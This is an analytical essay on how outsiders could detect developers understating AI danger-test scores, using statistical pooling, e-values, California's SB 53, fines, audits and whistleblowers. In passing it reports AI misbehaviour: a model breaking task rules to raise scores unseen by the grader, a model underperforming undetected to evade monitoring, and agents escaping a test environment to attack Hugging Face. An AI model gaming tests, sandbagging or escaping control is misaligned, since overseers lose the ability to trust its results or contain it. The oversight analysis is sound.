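The published ratings did not show that Meta had tested 27 variants, and perhaps no statistical test of those ratings could have, since a developer that always publishes its best result may leave no statistical trace. The practice became known because Meta tested the variants on LMArena, a platform it didn't control. LMArena knew about every test and told competitors that such testing took place, and any visitor to the site could talk to the variants.

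An outside record is of limited use if its holder keeps it private. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with more than 400 public models. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and others, according to its *FAQ*, so it has a commercial reason to protect their confidentiality. However, it published contests from its records when Maverick caused a public dispute.

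Usually only the developer has a complete record of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It runs most of them on its own systems, often on versions of the model that the public never sees, so no outsider could count the attempts as Singh and colleagues did. Among outside partners, Pattern Labs knows how often it ran its hacking challenges on o3, and Deloitte would know if Anthropic had asked it to grade a second human trial of Opus 4, but neither would necessarily know about tests that the developer ran alone and discarded. Employees might know about those tests, and Yann LeCun's remarks about the Llama 4 benchmarks did come from inside Meta.

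An organization that owns a test of dangerous capabilities could keep a fuller record by holding the questions and scoring every attempt itself, much as LMArena collects and counts votes itself. It would then know how many variants a developer had submitted and how each had scored, though it would need the right to publish those figures. It still couldn't see a developer's internal practice runs on similar questions. Only the developer could disclose those, for instance by registering every planned run in advance.

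## Pooling evidence across one developer's releases

Outsiders who can't see a developer's internal runs can still look for bias across its published reports as they accumulate. A bias too small to detect in one model report might become detectable over ten or twenty if it keeps pushing the scores in the same direction. This requires many reports and, ideally, the same test for dangerous capabilities in each. Anthropic is a good candidate because it publishes often and in detail.

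### Anthropic's reports and the tests in them

Anthropic published at least 19 model reports between February 2025 and November 2026, counting each shared report once. *Anthropic's large language models* (systems-analysis.ru) gives the dates up to June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists most of the later releases on its Transparency Hub.

- 2025 (six reports): Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4), Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.
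- 2026 (13 reports): Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

That is between ten and eleven reports a year. The pace since May 2025 has been about seven or eight a year without the reports that cover only the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models.

The danger tests changed almost as often as the models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has one of the longest records. In February 2025 Anthropic set the threshold at expert-level performance in every subfield of virology, and showed the score only in a chart. In May it switched to a threshold of 22.1%, the experts' average score, and declared the test saturated because even the older Sonnet 3.7 had passed it. In August the *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave no score, because Anthropic was giving saturated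 tests low priority. The test returned in September in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which gave scores of 39.7% for Sonnet 4.5, 42.9% for Opus 4.1 and 41.1% for Opus 4.

The Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 reports both describe a prompt with ten worked examples and a threshold of 22.1%. If Opus 4.1 had the same set-up, the longest documented run without a change is three releases. The old implementation, which Anthropic has since replaced, could have lasted at most 13 releases, from Claude 4 to Opus 5, and only if nothing else about the test changed in that time.

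Other tests had shorter or more eventful records.

| Test | Where it appeared | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | February 2025 to September 2026 | One task became two in May 2025 |
| Human trial of attack planning | February and May 2025 | Deloitte updated the grading rubric, and Anthropic ran no human trials for the next two releases |
| 33 bioweapons questions | February and May 2025 | Anthropic called the human grading unreliable, and the test was gone by August |
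| DNA screening evasion | May 2025 to September 2026 | Six criteria became five, the threshold changed, and Anthropic plans to drop the test |
| Creative biology questions | May, August and September 2025 | No stated change, but the test was gone by September 2026 |

Anthropic usually had a sensible reason for changing its evaluations. In late 2025 it dropped two variants of an AI research task that prohibited certain shortcuts. The test software repeatedly prompted the model to do better, which often led it to break the rules, and the grader didn't always detect this, so the scores were too high. Dropping the variants would have deprived an outsider of a long, consistent series, but keeping them would have meant pooling bad measurements.

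Changing a test's threshold can matter more than changing its questions. In 2025, a model reached the DNA test's threshold if it could design working DNA that evaded multiple screening methods for at least one pathogen. By September 2026, even the "low concern" level required success on all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen, so it fell short of the new level but may have reached the old threshold. The change made no practical difference because Anthropic already applied the safeguards for known weapons, but an outsider who recorded only whether each model passed would have missed it.

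Anthropic also revised some old scores. Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 17 of the 33 bioweapons questions according to its own report, and on 18 according to the next one. Opus 4's score on the second long-form virology task was 0.72 in May 2025 and 0.75 in September. The largest revision was in the human trial, where Deloitte's updated rubric cut Sonnet 3.7's ratio from about 2.1 to 1.53. If the old rubric had raised the other ratios in the same proportion, Opus 4's would have been about 3.5, above the limit of 2.8, and Sonnet 4's would have been about 2.3, below it, so Anthropic's decisions about both models would have been the same.

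The RNA design task is now a better place to look for scores that are too low, because it concerns novel weapons, but its record is short. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* dates the task to the Opus 4.8 report of May 2026, so at most nine reports up to November could include it. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview report from a month earlier, lists a similar task.

### Adding up the gaps

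Pooling turns each report into a single number that an outsider can add to the others:

1. Predict the score an honest and thorough test would give, for instance from the results of similarly capable models made by other developers.
2. Subtract the reported score from the expected one, and divide by the standard deviation of honest gaps, which is how far such predictions typically miss. A positive result means that the danger score is lower than expected.
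3. Add up these standardized gaps.
4. Divide the sum by √n, where n is the number of releases.

**Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n**

Stouffer and colleagues used this method in *The American Soldier* (1949), a study of US troops in the Second World War. Chance errors partly cancel, so the sum of n independent gaps, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of only √n. Dividing the sum by √n gives Z a standard deviation of 1, so an honest developer's Z will exceed 1.645 only 5% of the time.

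For example, suppose an outsider expected Sonnet 4.5 to match Opus 4.1's 42.9% on the virology test, and that gaps under honest reporting have a standard deviation of 4 points. The reported 39.7% gives a standardized gap of 3.2 / 4, or 0.8, which is unremarkable. If the next four releases had standardized gaps of 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.9, the five gaps would sum to 2.7 and Z would be 2.7 / √5, or 1.21, still too low to flag. If five more releases had the same five gaps, Z would rise to 5.4 / √10, or 1.71, and the outsider would flag the developer.

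A developer's own earlier scores are a poor basis for the prediction, although Opus 4.1's score is convenient for showing the arithmetic. If Anthropic had started understating every score by three points, the bias would affect only the gap between the first understated score and the one before it. It would cancel out of every later gap, so each later score would look normal next to the previous one.

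If bias shifts every gap by δ standard deviations, it adds nδ to the sum and √n × δ to Z. To flag the developer 80% of the time, the average Z must be 0.84 above the cutoff, so √n × δ must be about 2.49. Squaring this gives the number of releases needed:

**n ≈ 6.2 / δ²**

The next table converts this into time at Anthropic's release pace. The second column is still based on an assumed standard deviation of 4 points for honest gaps.

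| Bias, δ | Bias in points | Releases needed | Time, all reports | Time, without Sonnet-only and Haiku-only reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25 | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 69 | 6.6 years | 9.2 years |

Pooling could therefore detect a fairly large bias within a year, but none of Anthropic's biology tests is documented as staying unchanged for seven consecutive releases. The smallest detectable bias is 1.4 standard deviations over three releases and 0.7 over 13, which is how long the old virology implementation could have lasted.

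After a test changes, an outsider can keep pooling only by making a new prediction for the new version. That requires results from other models on the same version, which may exist only inside the company. The smaller biases in the table are also no larger than some of the score shifts caused by changes Anthropic made for ordinary reasons, such as the three or four points from the new virology implementation.

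A developer could help outsiders by continuing to run old tests that no longer affect its decisions. Anthropic called the virology test saturated because models had passed the experts' average, although scores could still rise considerably. Of three biology benchmarks, Ho and Berg considered it the only one that wasn't largely saturated. Such a test can no longer rule out danger, but it can still help outsiders check whether a developer's scores are consistent.

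### When one mistake affects many releases

The calculation assumes the gaps are independent, which is unlikely for one developer. The same team may reuse its prompts, grading software and questions for years, so one mistake can affect many scores. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic attributed a drop on one part of the DNA test to the way newer models approached molecular biology. Three months later it said an error had produced wrong scores on that part and one other, and it corrected them for all the models shown.

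If every pair of gaps has a correlation of ρ, n releases provide only as much information as this number of independent ones:

**effective number of releases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If the gaps are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is n. A correlation of ρ between each pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. At a correlation of only 0.1, 25 releases provide as much information as 7.4 independent ones, and 69 provide as much as 8.8. The effective number of independent releases can't exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this case. Putting ten into the earlier formula gives a smallest detectable bias of about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting a bias of one standard deviation would take 15 releases instead of seven, and no number of releases would be enough to reliably detect a bias of half a standard deviation.

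A test that ignores the correlation flags too many honest developers. At a correlation of 0.1, its false-positive rate would be 19% after 25 releases and 28% after 69, instead of the intended 5%.

The correlation is also hard to estimate from a few releases, so two outsiders could reasonably choose different values and reach different verdicts. An outsider who assumed a correlation of 0.3 would have an effective number of releases of at most 3.3 and could not reliably detect a bias smaller than about 1.4 standard deviations.

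### When the expected score is wrong

A more basic weakness of pooling is that the outsider can't distinguish a persistent error in the expected score from bias. If the outsider's predictions are always two points too high, the gaps will be the same as if the predictions were right and the developer understated every score by two points. More data makes the outsider more likely to mistake such an error for bias. If the gaps are independent, an error of 0.3 standard deviations would lead the outsider to flag an honest developer 44% of the time after 25 releases and 80% after 69.

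Such errors are likely because models have uneven skills. Haiku 5.5 is a small model that Anthropic considers well below Mythos 5.1 at developing novel weapons, yet it did better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 on the virology test but higher on both long-form virology tasks. An outsider who predicted danger scores from general ability would have got some of these comparisons wrong, and could keep making such errors if a developer's models were always weaker in one field.

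Differences in method also cause misleading gaps between scores. On the first long-form task, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 in September 2025, while the generally much stronger Mythos 5.1 scored only 0.81 a year later. These scores may not be comparable, because the earlier one was the best of five attempts and the later report doesn't say how many attempts were made. On the second task, Opus 4.1 scored 0.67, compared with 0.72 for Opus 4. Anthropic explained in the next report that it hadn't used a version of Opus 4.1 without safeguards, so refusals may have lowered the score. That would bias the result, but Anthropic disclosed it, and it isn't evidence of an intention to mislead.

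MCNAIR's reviewers raised the possibility of a bias that could persist for years. They estimated that human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times as many resources as Mythos 5.1, and worried that the model's budget was too small for it to show its full ability. If Anthropic kept that budget for every release, all the scores could be too low. But an outsider who based predictions on earlier results would expect low scores and see no gap between the predictions and the new results.

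Recalibrating predictions against the developer's past reports would cause the same problem. It would correct a persistent error in the predictions, but it would also hide any persistent bias in the scores. To tell the two apart, outsiders need information from another source, such as an independent test of at least some of the models.

### Checking after every release

Even if the predictions are sound and the gaps are independent, the outsider has to decide when to run the test. Waiting for 25 releases means reporting nothing for more than two years, so the outsider may want to recalculate Z after each release and announce a problem as soon as Z passes the cutoff.

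Repeated checks give an honest developer's results many chances to look bad by luck. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly this risk grows in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). For a two-sided test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm was 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 25% after 20. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

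E-values allow continuous monitoring without this problem. An outsider starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the developer's honesty at each release. The bets are fair, so the stake stays the same on average if the developer is honest. If it grows large, either the outsider was lucky or the developer was not honest. Ville proved in *Étude critique de la notion de collectif* (1939) that someone making fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying their stake by 20. An outsider who flags a developer only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever flagging an honest one, however often they check.

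For normally distributed gaps with a standard deviation of 1, one such bet multiplies the stake by

**e^(b × gap − b²/2)**

Here b is the size of bias the outsider is betting on. A gap larger than b/2 increases the stake, and a smaller one reduces it. Subtracting b²/2 makes the average multiplier exactly 1 when the average gap is zero. The next table shows an invented series of gaps with b set to 1.

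| Release | Gap | Stake multiplied by | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.06 | 11.0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.72 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.01 | 27.1 |

The stake passes 20 at the sixth release. The ordinary test would have flagged the developer at the third, when Z was 2.25, but its false-positive rate would no longer have been 5%.

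Continuous monitoring lengthens the wait for detection. If the outsider bets on the right size of bias, reaching an 80% chance of detection takes about 11 releases instead of seven for a bias of one standard deviation, and about 38 instead of 25 for a bias of half a standard deviation. However, a large bias or a run of large gaps can end the wait early, and the outsider can publish the stake after every release.

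With a fixed b, this is essentially the sequential test that Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Shafer's *Testing by Betting* (2021) explains the betting interpretation, and *Safe Testing*, by Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, develops the theory of tests that stay valid no matter when the investigator stops. The outsider can also change b between releases, as long as the choice depends only on past results.

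E-values still require each bet to be fair given everything that happened before, and a shared grading error or a persistent mistake in the expected score makes the bets unfair. An outsider who always expected scores half a standard deviation too high would keep winning bets against an honest developer.

E-values can be used to combine several tests from the same report, even though the tests' errors are probably related. Multiplying these e-values would count some of the same evidence twice. Vovk and Wang show in *E-values: Calibration, Combination and Applications* (2021) that the average of e-values is always a valid e-value, however closely the tests are related. The outsider can therefore average the e-values within each report and, if the reports are independent, multiply the averages across reports.

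### One developer or the whole industry

Pooling across developers gives a larger sample much sooner. The earlier comparison of eight developers did this at one point in time, and an outsider could add every later release. The virology test is a natural choice because major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though they haven't all used the same version.

Suppose ten developers publish five comparable reports each, with independent gaps. If all of them understate their danger scores by half a standard deviation, a pooled test of the 50 reports will detect it 97% of the time, while a test of any one company's five reports will detect it only 30% of the time. The outsider could be fairly confident that the industry's scores were too low on average, but couldn't tell which companies were responsible. A regulator could use such a finding to justify stricter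 reporting rules for everyone, but an individual company would have little reason to fear it.

Pooling across developers works badly when only one is biased. If one developer understates its scores by one standard deviation and the other nine are honest, the pooled test would flag the industry 17% of the time, while testing that developer alone would catch it 72% of the time. But an outsider who doesn't know which developer is biased would have to test all ten, and if all were honest, at least one would fail about 40% of the time. Lowering that to 5% requires a stricter cutoff for each developer, which reduces the chance of catching the biased one to about 37%.

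If an outsider's predictions are too high for every developer, subtracting the industry's average gap between predicted and reported scores from each developer's gap can correct the error. But this also hides any bias the developers share, so if all ten understated their scores by the same amount, each would look normal.

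## California's SB 53 and the complaint against OpenAI

A developer has little reason to fear a statistical flag unless it leads to a loss. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which penalizes misleading safety reports, took effect in January 2026. By September a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

### What the law requires

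The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days.

When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report. An ordinary model report will do, as long as it includes summaries of:

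- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company made under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators
- the other steps it took to follow the framework.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

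The act asks only for summaries, so a company can comply without publishing the number of questions in a test, the prompts or any scores. The act encourages developers to follow the industry's best reporting practices but doesn't require them to. A compliant report could therefore leave outsiders without any data for a forensic test. Companies may also redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, which could help a later investigation.

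The act bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would not protect a developer that invented a score, but it might well protect one that stopped improving its prompts once a danger score looked safe, because there is no agreement on how much elicitation is enough.

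Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, but the act doesn't specify how to count violations. A California Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. For three of them, it describes three tiers of capability. For loss of control, for example, a Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios, while a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods.

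The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, looked for these tiers in the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the cards mentioned a tier for any risk. Since SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, Midas alleged that each release broke the law.

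OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the new document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework and published the results. Midas objected that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

The wording gives OpenAI a partial defense. OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but did not expressly promise to publish a tier. It committed to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

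However, the act requires a summary of the results of these assessments, and if OpenAI assigned Astra a tier internally, that tier would seem to count as a result. Readers can probably infer the tier for cyberattacks, because Tier 3 closely resembles the "Critical" level in the older framework, but they can't infer it for loss of control. OpenAI did disclose that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. That seems relevant to Tier 2, but OpenAI didn't explain what it meant for the model's tier.

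Midas needed no statistics to find the omission. It read the framework, searched the cards, and anyone can repeat the check.

Close reading can end in a dispute about wording, as it did with an earlier complaint from Midas. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. Midas argued that this rating required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

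### The attorney general's lawsuit

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in 2026, but over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and said in its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

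Some of the alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 forbids. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. But the title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and the case centers on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. OpenAI told the state that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, so no forensic test or close reader uncovered it.

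Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, although the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the allegation is accurate, even an investigator with subpoena power can struggle to see a developer's internal records.

### How large a loss has to be

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offense as a decision under uncertainty. A potential offender weighs the gain against the chance of being caught and the loss that would follow. If the offender cares only about the average outcome, the penalty deters the offense when

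**p × L > G**

- p is the probability of being caught.
- L is everything the offender then loses.
- G is the gain from the offense.

A heavy loss can make up for a low chance of detection, because halving p and doubling L leaves the expected penalty unchanged. Becker noted that this trade could save money, since catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs little. But offenders who dislike risk respond more to a heavier loss, while those who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of being caught.

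This rule needs a correction when honest companies can suffer the same loss. Suppose that a test flags biased reports with a probability equal to its power, and honest ones at its false-positive rate. An honest developer then expects to lose the false-positive rate times L. A biased one expects to lose the power times L but also gains G. Honesty is the better choice only if

**(power − false-positive rate) × L > G**

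A test that flagged honest and biased developers equally often would not deter bias, however large the fine. Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986) makes the same point about courts, where wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do.

The earlier test for results clustering under a threshold had a power of 26% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The difference is about 22 percentage points, so a loss of $1 million would deter only gains of up to about $0.2 million. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version of the bill would have deterred gains of up to $2.2 million. Deterring a gain of $100 million would take a loss of about $450 million.

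These illustrative sums make SB 53 look stronger than it is because they are based on the state collecting the full penalty after every flag. But the attorney general would have to prove a violation, and a statistical anomaly alone would probably not be enough.

A gain of $100 million is plausible for a large developer. After OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level, its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If a developer spent $500 million on computing covered by a rule requiring such monitoring, avoiding the rule would save $100 million. OpenAI said its stronger security had also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026).

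OpenAI took on those costs after reporting the danger itself, so developers don't always act on the incentive to report low scores. But they do feel it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

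Raising the fine to $450 million would also hurt honest developers. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, each would lose about $16 million on average every time someone ran the test.

### Fines and lawsuits elsewhere

Other state laws are unlikely to impose such a loss. The Institute for Security and Technology lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 alongside SB 53. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if ten states each imposed California's maximum for the same report, the total would be only $10 million.

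The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, and 3% of that would be about $600 million. A regulator would presumably keep the maximum for serious cases, but it is the only one of these penalties that clearly reaches the required size.

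California's unfair competition law could also lead to large penalties. It allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each affected customer as a separate violation. At the maximum, 180,000 violations would cost $450 million. Bonta may therefore have more to gain from this older law than from SB 53.

As developers go public, they will also face lawsuits from shareholders. US securities law bars companies from misleading investors about material facts, and investors can sue if the share price falls when the truth emerges. If OpenAI is worth $730 billion, as Gallagher puts it, a 1% fall in its value would cost shareholders $7.3 billion. Settlements usually recover only a small part of such losses. In most of these cases, investors have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which forensic tests can't show.

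A scandal can also lead to new laws. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed.

### Reputation

Companies that mislead their investors usually lose much more from the damage to their reputation than from fines. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) covers 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted against for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm.

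To estimate the damage to reputation, they took the fall in each firm's share value when the news came out and subtracted the legal penalties and the part of the fall that only corrected the earlier inflated price. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors expected lower sales and higher costs of borrowing and contracting.

For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth emerged, plus $0.36 to legal penalties and $2.71 to damaged reputation. Overall, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. The method counts anything else that lowered the share price as reputational damage, and the sample includes only firms that the SEC pursued, so less serious cases may cost less. But if a comparable effect applied to AI developers, it could easily be large enough, since a loss of $450 million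 is only 0.06% of $730 billion.

Whether the reputational penalty would apply depends on who the misreporting harms. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, with little sign of a separate reputational loss. This is probably because pollution mostly harms neighbors, while false accounts harm the investors and lenders a company needs.

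An inflated coding score resembles false accounts, because customers pay for a capability they don't get. An understated score on a bioweapons test is closer to pollution, because the danger falls mainly on the public, and a customer who uses the model to write software still gets the product they paid for. Some customers may leave a developer they no longer trust, and governments that buy AI systems or rely on developers' safety reports have more reason to care. Even so, the larger estimate probably overstates the reputational cost of hiding a danger.

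### How much fraud comes to light

Even in corporate finance, where public companies must have independent audits, most fraud seems to stay hidden. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate comes from comparing Arthur Andersen's former clients with other companies after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them closely. If these companies had committed fraud about as often as others before the collapse, any extra fraud found among them must have been due to the extra scrutiny. The true share could be lower than a third, because some frauds presumably went undetected despite the extra scrutiny.

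They also estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year. So large reputational losses and a one-in-three chance of detection don't stop fraud, although there might be much more fraud without them.

With a one-in-three chance of detection and no false alarms, a $300 million loss would deter a developer from seeking a $100 million gain. AI developers' danger scores probably get less scrutiny than company accounts do.

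### Using weak tests to choose whom to audit

A weak test can still help if a flag leads to an audit instead of a penalty. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could look for discarded runs and compare the results with the published report.

The clustering test flagged a developer if at least seven of eight results fell just below their thresholds. Lowering the requirement to six would flag 55% of biased developers and 14% of honest ones. Punishing developers on that basis would be unfair, but an accurate audit would clear the honest ones.

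If outsiders examined 100 such sets of results, of which 25 were biased, the looser rule would flag about 14 biased sets and 11 honest ones. Auditing the 25 flagged sets would expose about 14 cases of bias, while auditing 25 sets at random would expose about six.

The next table shows how this changes the loss needed to deter a developer that stands to gain $100 million. The last row assumes that the audit exposes 80% of the biased developers it examines and wrongly finds 5% of the honest ones biased.

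| Method | Biased developers penalized | Honest developers penalized | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of eight, no audit | 26% | 3.5% | $450 million |
| Six of eight, no audit | 55% | 14% | $250 million |
| Six of eight, then a perfect audit | 55% | 0% | $180 million |
| Six of eight, then an imperfect audit | 44% | 0.7% | $230 million |

Audits can catch some selective reporting that leaves no statistical trace. A developer whose biased results look the same as honest ones would be flagged 14% of the time, as often as an honest developer. The test alone would not deter it, because biased reporting would add no risk. If a perfect audit followed each flag, the developer would have a 14% chance of being exposed, and a loss of about $690 million upon exposure would deter it from biasing its results for a gain of $100 million. Random audits would work the same way.

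Nobody could run this screen on the three reports from 2025, because their text contained only four results with numerical thresholds. Auditors could start with other warning signs, such as a dropped test, a large gap between a developer's score and an outsider's, or a missing risk tier.

California passed laws in 2026 with what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026), argues that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

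Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

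AI auditors would have a harder job, because they can't measure danger as directly as emissions. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, adds that an audit achieves little if the developer's own framework is too vague to violate. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed such a framework without learning whether the company's danger scores were accurate.

### Employees who report misconduct

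Employees can expose bias that no outsider would find, because some of them know which runs the company discarded. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, so the act would protect a covered employee who reported that a company had lied about a bioweapons test. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer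 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

The protection has gaps. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who is eligible, and according to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers had removed contractors from coverage. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a discarded run might not be covered. However, SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects employees in general when they report violations to the government. SB 53's own protection does not cover disclosures to journalists.

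SB 53 also offers no reward, which may matter more. In the 2010 study, employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can claim a share of the money the government recovers from fraud, and 14% in industries without such rewards. In 82% of the cases that named the employee who came forward, that employee alleged that the company had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their job. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases, so employees of AI developers could have a financial reason to report misleading statements to investors.

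### Whether a small chance of exposure is enough

Scrutiny plausibly deters misreporting even when each test is weak. Published reports stay public, so a developer has to worry about any test that someone might later run on them, as well as any employee who knew about the misreporting. The risk grows with each biased report. If each had an independent 10% chance of exposure, a developer that published ten a year would have about a 65% chance of exposure within the year.

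Individuals can also lose more than their companies do. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 93% of the people whom US authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement action. An executive may therefore refuse a risk that would look worthwhile for the company.

But these chances may not be independent, because a test that can't detect one company's method of selecting results may miss the same bias in all ten reports. Research on crime also suggests that a heavy loss is a poor substitute for a high chance of being caught. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) found much more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of certain punishment than for that of severe punishment. Most of that evidence concerns individuals and street crime, though,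 and companies with lawyers may weigh the risks more carefully.

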